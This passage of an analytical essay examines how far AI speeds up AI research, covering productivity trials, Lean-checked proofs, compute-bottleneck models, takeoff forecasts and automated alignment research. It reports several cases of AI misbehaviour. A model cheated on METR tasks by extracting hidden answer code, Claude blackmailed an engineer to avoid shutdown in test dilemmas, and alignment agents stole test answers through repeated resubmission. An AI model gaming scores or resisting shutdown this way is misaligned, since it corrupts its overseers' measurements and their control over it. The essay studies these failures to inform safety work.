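How much this slows AI development depends on how much of that development needs open-ended research, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. If most progress comes from improving well-defined scores, agents could speed it up greatly without writing a good paper.

### Timing programmers and researchers

Programmers can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial, in which 16 developers did 246 tasks on their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or banned for each task. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

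METR (2026) then ran a larger trial, with better tools, on ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By late 2025, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than it measured, but calls its data very weak evidence of the speedup's size.

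A third design avoids the problem by giving everyone the same task and some form of AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight.

| Trial | Baseline | Speedup | Confidence interval |
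|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | No AI | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | No AI | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | No AI | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |
| 2026 pilot, Fable 5 | Opus 4.6 | 1.8 | |

In the first three rows, the speedup is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. The figure of 1.8 can't be compared with them, because its baseline is people who already had a good AI model. The speedup over working with no AI could be much larger. But the pilot covered one task with an easily measured goal, and it counted hours of human work, not the time until the result arrived. All four figures are for single tasks, so they don't measure how much sooner a research project would finish.

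### The companies' own figures

AI companies report larger speedups, which they measure in different ways. According to METR, Anthropic says its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before AI. More code doesn't necessarily mean more research, since a program can be longer without doing more. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, still argues that the figure implies individual researchers are working more than twice as fast. He gives this as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree.

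How much extra code speeds up research depends on how far it can make up for a shortage of everything else. Suppose coding used to take half of a team's time and every project needs a fixed mixture of coding and other work. Even with instant coding, the team could finish only twice as many projects and use only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code therefore means either that much of the new code adds little, or that the mixture isn't fixed and researchers can substitute code for some of the thinking. For example, they might try ten versions of an idea instead of working out which is best. Economists often model this kind of substitution by raising each input to the power of its share of the work. If coding had a one-third share, 8 times as much code would give 8^(1/3) = 2 times as much research.

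Surveys are even weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had saved its researchers several weeks in post-training a smaller model. Nobody can convert those weeks into a speedup without knowing how long the work normally takes.

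The closest thing to an estimate of project speedup comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was based on internal data and staff interviews. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many tests gives a similar figure of 1.9.

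The doubling is relative to Anthropic's own earlier pace, when its staff already used AI. It also has other causes, though METR thinks AI's work on AI research probably accounts for most of it. If that work accounts for just over half of the extra progress, AI alone has made progress about 1.5 times as fast, which agrees with the "at least" 1.5 that Anthropic gave when it released Claude Opus 5.5. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing. Outsiders can't assess this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks.

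A doubling at Anthropic is compatible with the failures in the tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues, because agents worked alone in those tests, while people at Anthropic can choose the questions and discard bad results. By Amdahl's law, AI could double a project's speed if it did half of the work almost instantly and left the other half to people. METR (2026) was uncertain but also thought it unlikely that Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far AI automates each one. Combining a list like this with the time researchers spend on each task would give a much better estimate of the share of the work that people still do.

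### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, verification no longer has to be slow. AI systems can now write proofs that a program called Lean can check. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from its axioms or from theorems it has already accepted. Readers still have to make sure that the theorem, as written in Lean, is the one they care about, but for that they only need to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

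The change is visible in OpenAI's own record. In October 2025 the company said that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a database of these problems, looked into the details, and the claim collapsed within days, according to the newsletter of the design firm ZURB. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. This time anyone could check the proofs without trusting OpenAI, and Bloom called the results "big news".

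Reliable checking also makes it worthwhile to run a huge number of attempts. Suppose 10,000 agents each produce a proof and only one is right. A test that wrongly passes 2% of bad proofs, the rate in the earlier drug-screening example, would let through about 200 false proofs. Lean should reject all the false ones. The Next Web reports that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. That is about a hundred years of agent time. It cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

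AI developers can also use automatic checks in training, by rewarding a model whenever its answer passes. This is one reason models have improved quickly at mathematics and coding, and more slowly at work that needs judgement.

Most of AI research has no equivalent of Lean. A computer can check a faster version of a program by comparing its output with the old version's. But a claim that one training method is better than another is about the average of many noisy runs, often on models nobody has built yet, and logical rules can't settle it. Automatic scoring can also fail when agents look for ways around it. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its programming tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. Sol's measured ability depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

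Even in mathematics, Lean can only check whether a proof is correct. When OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result, nobody outside the company could check the proof because OpenAI hadn't published it. Two researchers working on related problems, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had already posted papers with Lean versions, and a dispute over credit followed. OpenAI later released its paper and a Lean version (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*), but checking a proof doesn't show who had an idea first. Vidmar (2026), in *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000*, reports that two mathematicians also recognised their own arguments, uncited, in the ten results from August.

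Understanding a proof is also slow. The ten results fill 249 pages and cost about $2,000 to generate. If a specialist can absorb five pages a day, reading them all would take 50 working days, and paying for that time would cost far more than the proofs did. Lean spares the specialist from looking for errors but doesn't shorten the reading. Other mathematicians can safely use the theorems in the meantime, but somebody still has to work through the proofs to see why the theorems are true or which other problems the same methods might solve.

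## What do these limits imply for forecasts of automated AI research?

Some forecasters expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, become better researchers as a result, and then improve it ever faster without new hardware. AI labour could grow very quickly, because better software lets the same chips run more and better AI researchers. But the number of chips available for experiments would stay the same. Much of the debate is therefore about how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute.

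### How a ceiling arises

Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, sets out the problem with a standard formula from economics in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists call it a production function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. Let K be the compute for experiments, L the amount of research labour and Y the pace of software progress. Then

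Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The parameter ρ sets how well compute and labour can replace each other. If ρ is 1, they are interchangeable. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α). The further ρ falls below 0, the less extra labour helps without extra compute. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution instead, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is 1 when ρ is 0.

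Let K, L and Y all equal 1 today, and suppose AI labour grows without limit while compute stays fixed. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero, and the pace can never exceed

maximum Y = α^(1/ρ)

With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, the maximum is 2⁵, or 32 times today's pace. The table gives the pace for other values, again with equal weights and fixed compute.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | A million times | Unlimited labour |
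|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The last row applies Amdahl's law to a project that spends half its time on something machines can't speed up. The other rows allow larger speedups because researchers can partly rearrange their work around the shortage.

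A thousandfold increase in labour is plausible. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that an AI agent uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, or 2 million if the estimate is ten times too high, while the largest AI companies employ thousands of people. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's models.

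The ceiling is just as sensitive to the weights. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, compute's weight should equal its share of research spending. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts that share at about two thirds. With that weight, the ceiling falls from 32 to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2 and from 5.7 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4.

A commenter on the forum version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* objects to assuming such a balance between labour and compute. The commenter imagines Bob, a single slow researcher with all of today's compute. Applying the formula to Bob's world with equal weights and ρ = −0.4 would suggest that billions of superintelligent helpers could make progress only a few times faster. Today's companies are already far faster than Bob, so labour must be much scarcer than compute in his world.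 It might be scarcer in today's companies too, since compute has grown faster than staff. If compute's weight were one third, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 would be 243. The spending shares are evidence against this, but they reflect only what companies believe compute is worth.

### Can AI research get around a shortage of compute?

Forethought wrote its note partly in reply to Epoch AI, which had used an estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and equipment in American manufacturing. That estimate is about 0.7, which corresponds to ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of less than six times today's pace. According to Forethought, estimates of ρ from across the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, so the ceiling could be between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

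The note gives good reasons not to apply these estimates directly to AI research. Most come from settings where the ratio of labour to equipment changed by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or millions. The estimates also describe factories that hired more workers, not smarter or faster ones. They tend to be higher when measured over longer periods, when firms have had time to reorganise production, and fast AI researchers might reorganise theirs in weeks.

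Researchers could also get more out of each unit of compute by running smaller experiments and extrapolating, designing experiments better, and stopping unpromising ones early. Some improvements, such as better software around an existing model, need few large experiments. Forethought's author considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. Both are informed guesses, based on talking to AI researchers and thinking through what abundant labour could do. The author gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone will multiply effective training compute (physical compute times software efficiency) by at least 100,000 in under a year.

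The strongest of these arguments is that better software lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models are informative, and that their number doesn't rise because developers use the efficiency gains to train better large models. Forethought answers that the number of these large experiments has fallen over the past decade without slowing progress.

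That history doesn't settle the matter, because total compute grew enormously over the same period. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few innovations that work best at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of how fixed compute could limit the gains from better algorithms. In it, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. The paper also offers a more hopeful interpretation, that developers found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected compute to keep growing.

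Whether useful experiments multiply matters even if there is no ceiling. Progress accelerates only if research yields enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Ho and Whitfill measure this with the returns to research, r, where doubling the research input multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. If the whole input grows with efficiency, progress accelerates when r is above 1. Their central estimates for three areas of AI are between about 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty ranges for two of them include values below 1.

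Those estimates don't account for fixed compute. At ρ = 0, with compute's weight at two thirds, doubling the labour multiplies the research input by only 2^(1/3). This cuts the effective returns to a third, about 0.4 to 0.6, so progress slows down. Even with equal weights, r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. Forethought calls the returns at ρ = 0 "comfortably good enough" for an explosion, but on these estimates that holds only if the number of useful experiments grows along with efficiency, because then both inputs grow together and the penalty disappears. So whether small experiments are informative enough may matter more than whether ρ is −0.2 or zero.

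### Estimating the parameter from company data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how AI companies respond to prices. If wages rise relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by buying much more compute per worker, the two must be good substitutes. In their first model, σ is the slope in

ln(compute per worker) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

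The data consist of 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, was 2.58 (ρ of about 0.6), which implies that extra labour could replace compute without limit.

The second model replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. This model gave an estimate of −0.10 for σ. In the theory, σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

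The two models disagree because one uses the price of a unit of computation and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies devoted a growing share of their spending to it. Economists infer from this pattern that computation is a good substitute for labor. But the largest training runs grew faster than computation became cheaper, so near-frontier experiments became more expensive. For example, if the price of computation halves while the largest run grows tenfold, one such experiment costs five times as much. By this measure, companies were spending a larger share on something that had become more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't easily do without it.

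The data are too weak to show which of these readings is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute in every company and every year. The second model therefore uses training compute to help explain research compute per worker, which they had calculated from training compute in the first place. That leaves little for prices to explain. The fixed ratio also makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

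Even the ratio for a single year is uncertain. The one-third figure comes from a report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used 90% of research and development compute and final training runs used 10%, a ratio of nine to one. The two figures may be based on different definitions of training. An error that stayed the same every year wouldn't affect the estimate of σ, but a ratio this poorly known could easily have changed over a decade.

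Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest ways to get better data. Companies could randomly give teams different amounts of labour and compute, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey would be cheap and would help establish the weights, but it would reveal almost nothing about ρ. With equal weights, doubling the labour makes progress 41% faster if ρ is zero, 40% faster if it is −0.2 and 38% faster if it is −0.4, differences too small for any manager to notice. With a hundred times the labour, progress would be 10, 6 or 3.9 times as fast, and a company could get that much labour for an experiment by using AI agents.

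### Four forecasts

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence follows in 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in AXRP's episode 50 (2026) that its timeline was close to the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing. Their group, the AI Futures Project, has revised its forecasts several times since then. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model did, largely because it predicted smaller speedups before that point. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder exists when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

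The latest revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moves the forecasts slightly earlier again and estimates that AI has progressed at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Its simplest method extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo assumes that uplift is now 2, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

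This result depends heavily on the starting value. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the speedup METR measured for its new group of developers in late 2025, as something like a lower bound. If the starting value is 1.04, the excess over 1 must grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes about 44 months. METR believes its measurement was too low, so the true answer is probably closer to Kokotajlo's.

The revision also added a limit, the time needed to train a new model before its improved software can help with research, which made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower. A third forecaster in the group suspects that other steps with a minimum duration are still missing, and therefore sets a six-month minimum for the takeoff in a quarter of the simulations. The model assumes progress on data keeps up with progress on algorithms. Lifland guesses that modelling data separately would delay the milestones a little.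 Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* similarly argues that data shortages would slow an explosion but not stop it.

Chan and colleagues calculate what could happen after AI has fully automated AI research. They start at today's pace, with software efficiency doubling in 4.5 months. Using averages from Ho and Whitfill's estimates, they find that each further doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings take

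4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. The calculation is conservative in one respect, because millions of AI researchers would presumably raise the pace as soon as they arrived.

But the formula leaves out compute and training time. If compute stays fixed and has a weight of two thirds, with ρ at zero, each doubling takes 46% longer than the last under the same estimates. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more. In their calculation, the third doubling takes less time than that, and the ninth takes about two weeks. If every doubling required a three-month run before it could contribute to the next, the pace would rise by only half. One-month runs would allow a 4.5-fold increase. Developers may be able to avoid some of this delay by improving an existing model repeatedly or by making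 training more efficient. Chan and colleagues discuss these limits, but they calculate their headline figure of 1.5 years on the assumption that none of them slows progress.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress, both of which must be fast enough for an intelligence explosion. Efficiency is the amount of AI labour that a given stock of chips can supply, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency (0.92) by that of research staff (0.86) and gets 1.07, just above the threshold of 1. The figure for capability is 3.45. Both figures exceed 1 in 49% of simulations that account for uncertainty in the inputs, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion.

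This model's main value for σ is 0.61, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.64. With equal and fixed weights, that would limit progress to about three times today's pace. An explosion is still possible because the weights change as AI takes over more tasks and the part of research that needs people shrinks. That shift is a reasonable objection to any forecast that treats today's bottleneck as permanent. But Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers and explicitly leaves out compute for experiments and training, so the 49% doesn't resolve the argument about compute limits.

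The capability figure may also be too high. It relies on METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, and implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. A program can score most of METR's tasks, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did badly on research questions that a program can't score. AI could therefore automate long tasks that are easy to check before short ones that need good judgement.

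The most sceptical of the four is by Cunningham and colleagues. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, and calculate that acceleration can sustain itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. Engineers at Anthropic reported becoming four times as productive with AI while the company's models gained 16 points. That is about 9% a point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. At 15% a point, they would have become about nine times as productive.

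Even 9% per point is probably too high, because the fourfold gain behind it comes from a staff survey and describes people's work, not research as a whole. If people's work has a weight of one third, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises total research effort by a factor of only 1.6, or about 3% per point. Cunningham and colleagues still don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon, because the gain per point seems to be rising.

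| Forecast | Experiment time | Compute for experiments | Verification | Other fixed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | Training runs now simulated | Compute trends are an input | No separate term | Six-month floor in some of one forecaster's simulations |
| Chan and colleagues | Discussed, not calculated | Discussed, not calculated | Not in the calculation | Not in the calculation |
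| Tadepalli | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Left out | Included, with uncertain values | Discussed, not calculated | Political delays discussed |

None of the four has a separate term for verification. The third forecaster at the AI Futures Project comes closest, suggesting that AI's honesty and judgement could become the bottleneck for automated coding. This may already be slowing the measured uplift, in which case the extrapolation already reflects some of the effect. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up work that is easy to check, such as making programs run faster, before work that is hard to check, such as designing new kinds of model. Progress could then come in spurts that end when the easily checked work runs out.

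Much of the verification in AI research also uses compute. If researchers have to repeat a run 32 times to detect a half-point gain, a thousand extra AI researchers, each with a new idea, will increase the demand for chips long before they increase the number of confirmed results.

### What laboratories can and can't test

Autonomous laboratories provide good evidence that speeding up one step doesn't necessarily speed up the whole project. In the catalyst study by Kavalsky and colleagues, making some steps up to 1,000 times faster saved almost no time. Forecasts that start from coding uplift have to allow for this too. If coding took half of a research project's time, making it 20 times faster would make the whole project 1.9 times faster. The AI Futures Project's model treats coding and research judgement separately, but many public claims about AI speedups don't.

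The laboratories can't reveal the value of ρ for AI research. No group has multiplied its planning effort a thousandfold while keeping the same robots and instruments. Even if one had, an experiment with furnaces wouldn't show how well a small training run predicts the result of a large one.

The closest evidence is the acceleration factor, which was only 1.3 in the clearest comparison with human experts, on a problem with one variable. This gives some reason to doubt that choosing experiments better will make up for a large shortage of compute. The evidence is weak, though, because AI research has far more variables and far more room for good judgement.

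A more general objection to using this evidence is that most of these laboratories ran on simple statistical methods or on models that are now old, whereas forecasts of an intelligence explosion concern AI that is much more capable than any scientist. The objection is valid for the numbers that depend on how capable the software is. Acceleration factors and hypothesis success rates should both improve, and there are signs that they already have. In the food-colouring test, Claude Opus 5 needed far fewer mixtures than Bayesian optimisation. In preliminary results quoted in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the same model matched human experts at judging which research ideas will work, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

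More capable software helps less with limits that don't depend on its intelligence. Claude's mixtures took five minutes each, the same as the optimiser's. A more capable system may avoid some experiments, but it is unclear how often this will be possible in AI research.

Better judgement can still save a great deal of time by reducing the number of training runs that must be done one after another. But even an AI with perfect judgement would need one run to confirm its choice, and only faster training or more chips would shorten that run.

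## Can automated alignment research keep up with automated AI development?

If AI makes AI development faster, developers will have less time to make each new system safe. Alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, would have to speed up too. Many alignment researchers hope to hand most of this work to AI, because human researchers are few and can't be copied.

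OpenAI made this plan well known in July 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team aimed to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, run many copies of it, and work out within four years how to control superintelligent AI. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured by that date. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike moved to Anthropic, which now pursues the plan openly. Anthropic says automation is increasingly important for safety research to keep pace "as AI begins to build itself".

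### Seventeen times or three times

An illustrative case shows why relative speed matters. Assume that people must do 5% of the work of making AI more capable and 30% of the alignment work, and that AI does the rest 100 times faster. Nobody has measured either share. By Amdahl's law, the speedups for the whole of each kind of work, compared with doing it without AI, are

capability: 1 / (0.05 + 0.95/100) ≈ 17

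alignment: 1 / (0.30 + 0.70/100) ≈ 3.3

Suppose that developing a new generation of models and aligning it used to take a year each. With these speedups, development takes 22 days and alignment takes 112. A company that doesn't wait for alignment to finish before starting the next generation would develop about 17 generations in the first year and finish aligning three of them. Faster AI wouldn't close the gap, because even if it did its share of the work 1,000 times faster, development would be about 20 times faster than it used to be and alignment about 3.3 times faster.

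The compute limits in forecasts of AI progress could change this picture a lot. If another 20% of capability work is waiting for large training runs that nobody can shorten, the capability speedup falls from 17 to 3.9, only slightly more than alignment's. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that alignment experiments often need much less compute than capability experiments. He adds that this may not last, because some alignment questions might require repeating the stage of training that uses the most compute in many different ways.

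So the gap depends on the 5% and 30% figures, and there are reasons to doubt that alignment needs that much more human work.

### Passing the test

The main reason to expect more human work in alignment is that success is hard to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (2026), explains why. Capability researchers can train a model, measure its performance on a benchmark and adjust the training. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model will do serious harm once people rely on it, and they can't safely test this by giving it the chance. They have to use stand-ins, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how well the results predict what the model will do in real use.

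A model can do well on a proxy measure without having the property that the proxy is meant to measure. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They then compared several sets of extra training data for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.

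| Extra training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI also reasoning about its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations advising a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The training methods in the last two rows did about equally well on this test, but not on other evaluations. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best on an older version of Anthropic's overall alignment assessment, although its training data was much less like the test and 28 times smaller. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it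 misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. A developer who had looked only at the first test would have thought the problem was solved. Finding the difference required a second, independent measure, which stops being independent once anyone uses it to choose between methods.

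Their results also give some reason for hope, since teaching Claude the reasons for good behaviour did carry over to other situations. But Anthropic still had this problem seven months later, when Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

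### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Some alignment problems do have a clear score, though, and on these AI agents have already done well. One is weak-to-strong supervision, which asks how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one that makes mistakes. The weak teacher stands in for people who will have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

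PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the best possible score is 80%, a student that scores 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked on this problem in parallel. They had to train a small model to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Each agent could propose ideas, train models, submit predictions for scoring and read the others' findings on a shared forum. Two of the researchers had earlier spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

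This is a much better result on one task, but it isn't a measured speedup. The people stopped after a week, so nobody knows how long they would have needed to reach 0.97. The agents also had far more working time than the two people, who would have put in 112 hours between them if they each worked eight hours a day for seven days.

The score of 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated too. The agents could submit as often as they liked, which let them keep whatever happened to score well on the test data. Some went further:

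- One way to steal the correct answers was to change a single prediction, resubmit, and see whether the score rose. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about.
- In a mathematics version of the task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and chose that.
- In a coding version, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and read off whether they worked.

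None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. When they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified the cheating entries.

The honest methods transferred unevenly to new data. The best one had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, where the human baseline was about half as high. The second-best scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse. The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, but the half-point gain was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the best method may not have been tested on the production systems.

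Wen and colleagues say that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took them far less time than coming up with solutions would have. This is evidence that people didn't need to do a large share of the work, at least on problems like this one. But people also chose the problem, put substantial effort into making the tests hard to cheat on, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from having ideas to designing good tests. Anthropic says it picked a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are less neat.

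### Ten failures and 1,601 attempts

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) was a follow-up closer to everyday alignment work. It covered ten common failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on a small model. Each idea got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

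The design addressed several of the earlier problems. Each failure had three to five tests, and the overall score was the geometric mean of their scores, so a method that left even one test unimproved scored zero. The evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The team withheld one further test from the agents and also used Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

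The best methods closed from 26% (for flattery) to 96% (for reward hacking, or gaming a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants) of the gap to a perfect score. For all ten failures, the best method also improved the score on the unseen test. The gains held on larger models and, in almost every case, in the Petri audits. This is better evidence of transfer than the April experiment's, and it suggests that using several tests at once helps, since the result did not generalise when the agents improved the score on only one test.

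The team also paid 28 alignment researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. On the four where a human idea earned a valid score above zero, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea. That's close to the eight hours each researcher was allowed, so the agents' advantage was mainly in cost and persistence. At $4 an hour each, five agents cost about $170 for 8.6 hours, not counting the chips, while one researcher cost up to $1,200. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is also unfair to the researchers, who could submit an idea but couldn't run it and improve it. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even so, on deception the agents' best method scored only about 20% higher than the best human proposal.

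In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align a stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its alignment training. In 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The whole plan relies on a weaker AI being able to align its successor in this way. But the 65% comes from Petri audits, which had been an independent check in the main experiments, and here Sonnet 5 used scores on those audits to choose training data. Given what Kutasov and colleagues found, the result needs confirmation on a measure that Sonnet 5 wasn't trying to improve.

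Another version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). In both versions, Chen and colleagues say the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They also expect alignment to get slower as failures get harder. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each attempt took three days instead of half an hour of training, five agents would need 90 days to make 150 attempts.

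### From work that is easy to check to the rest

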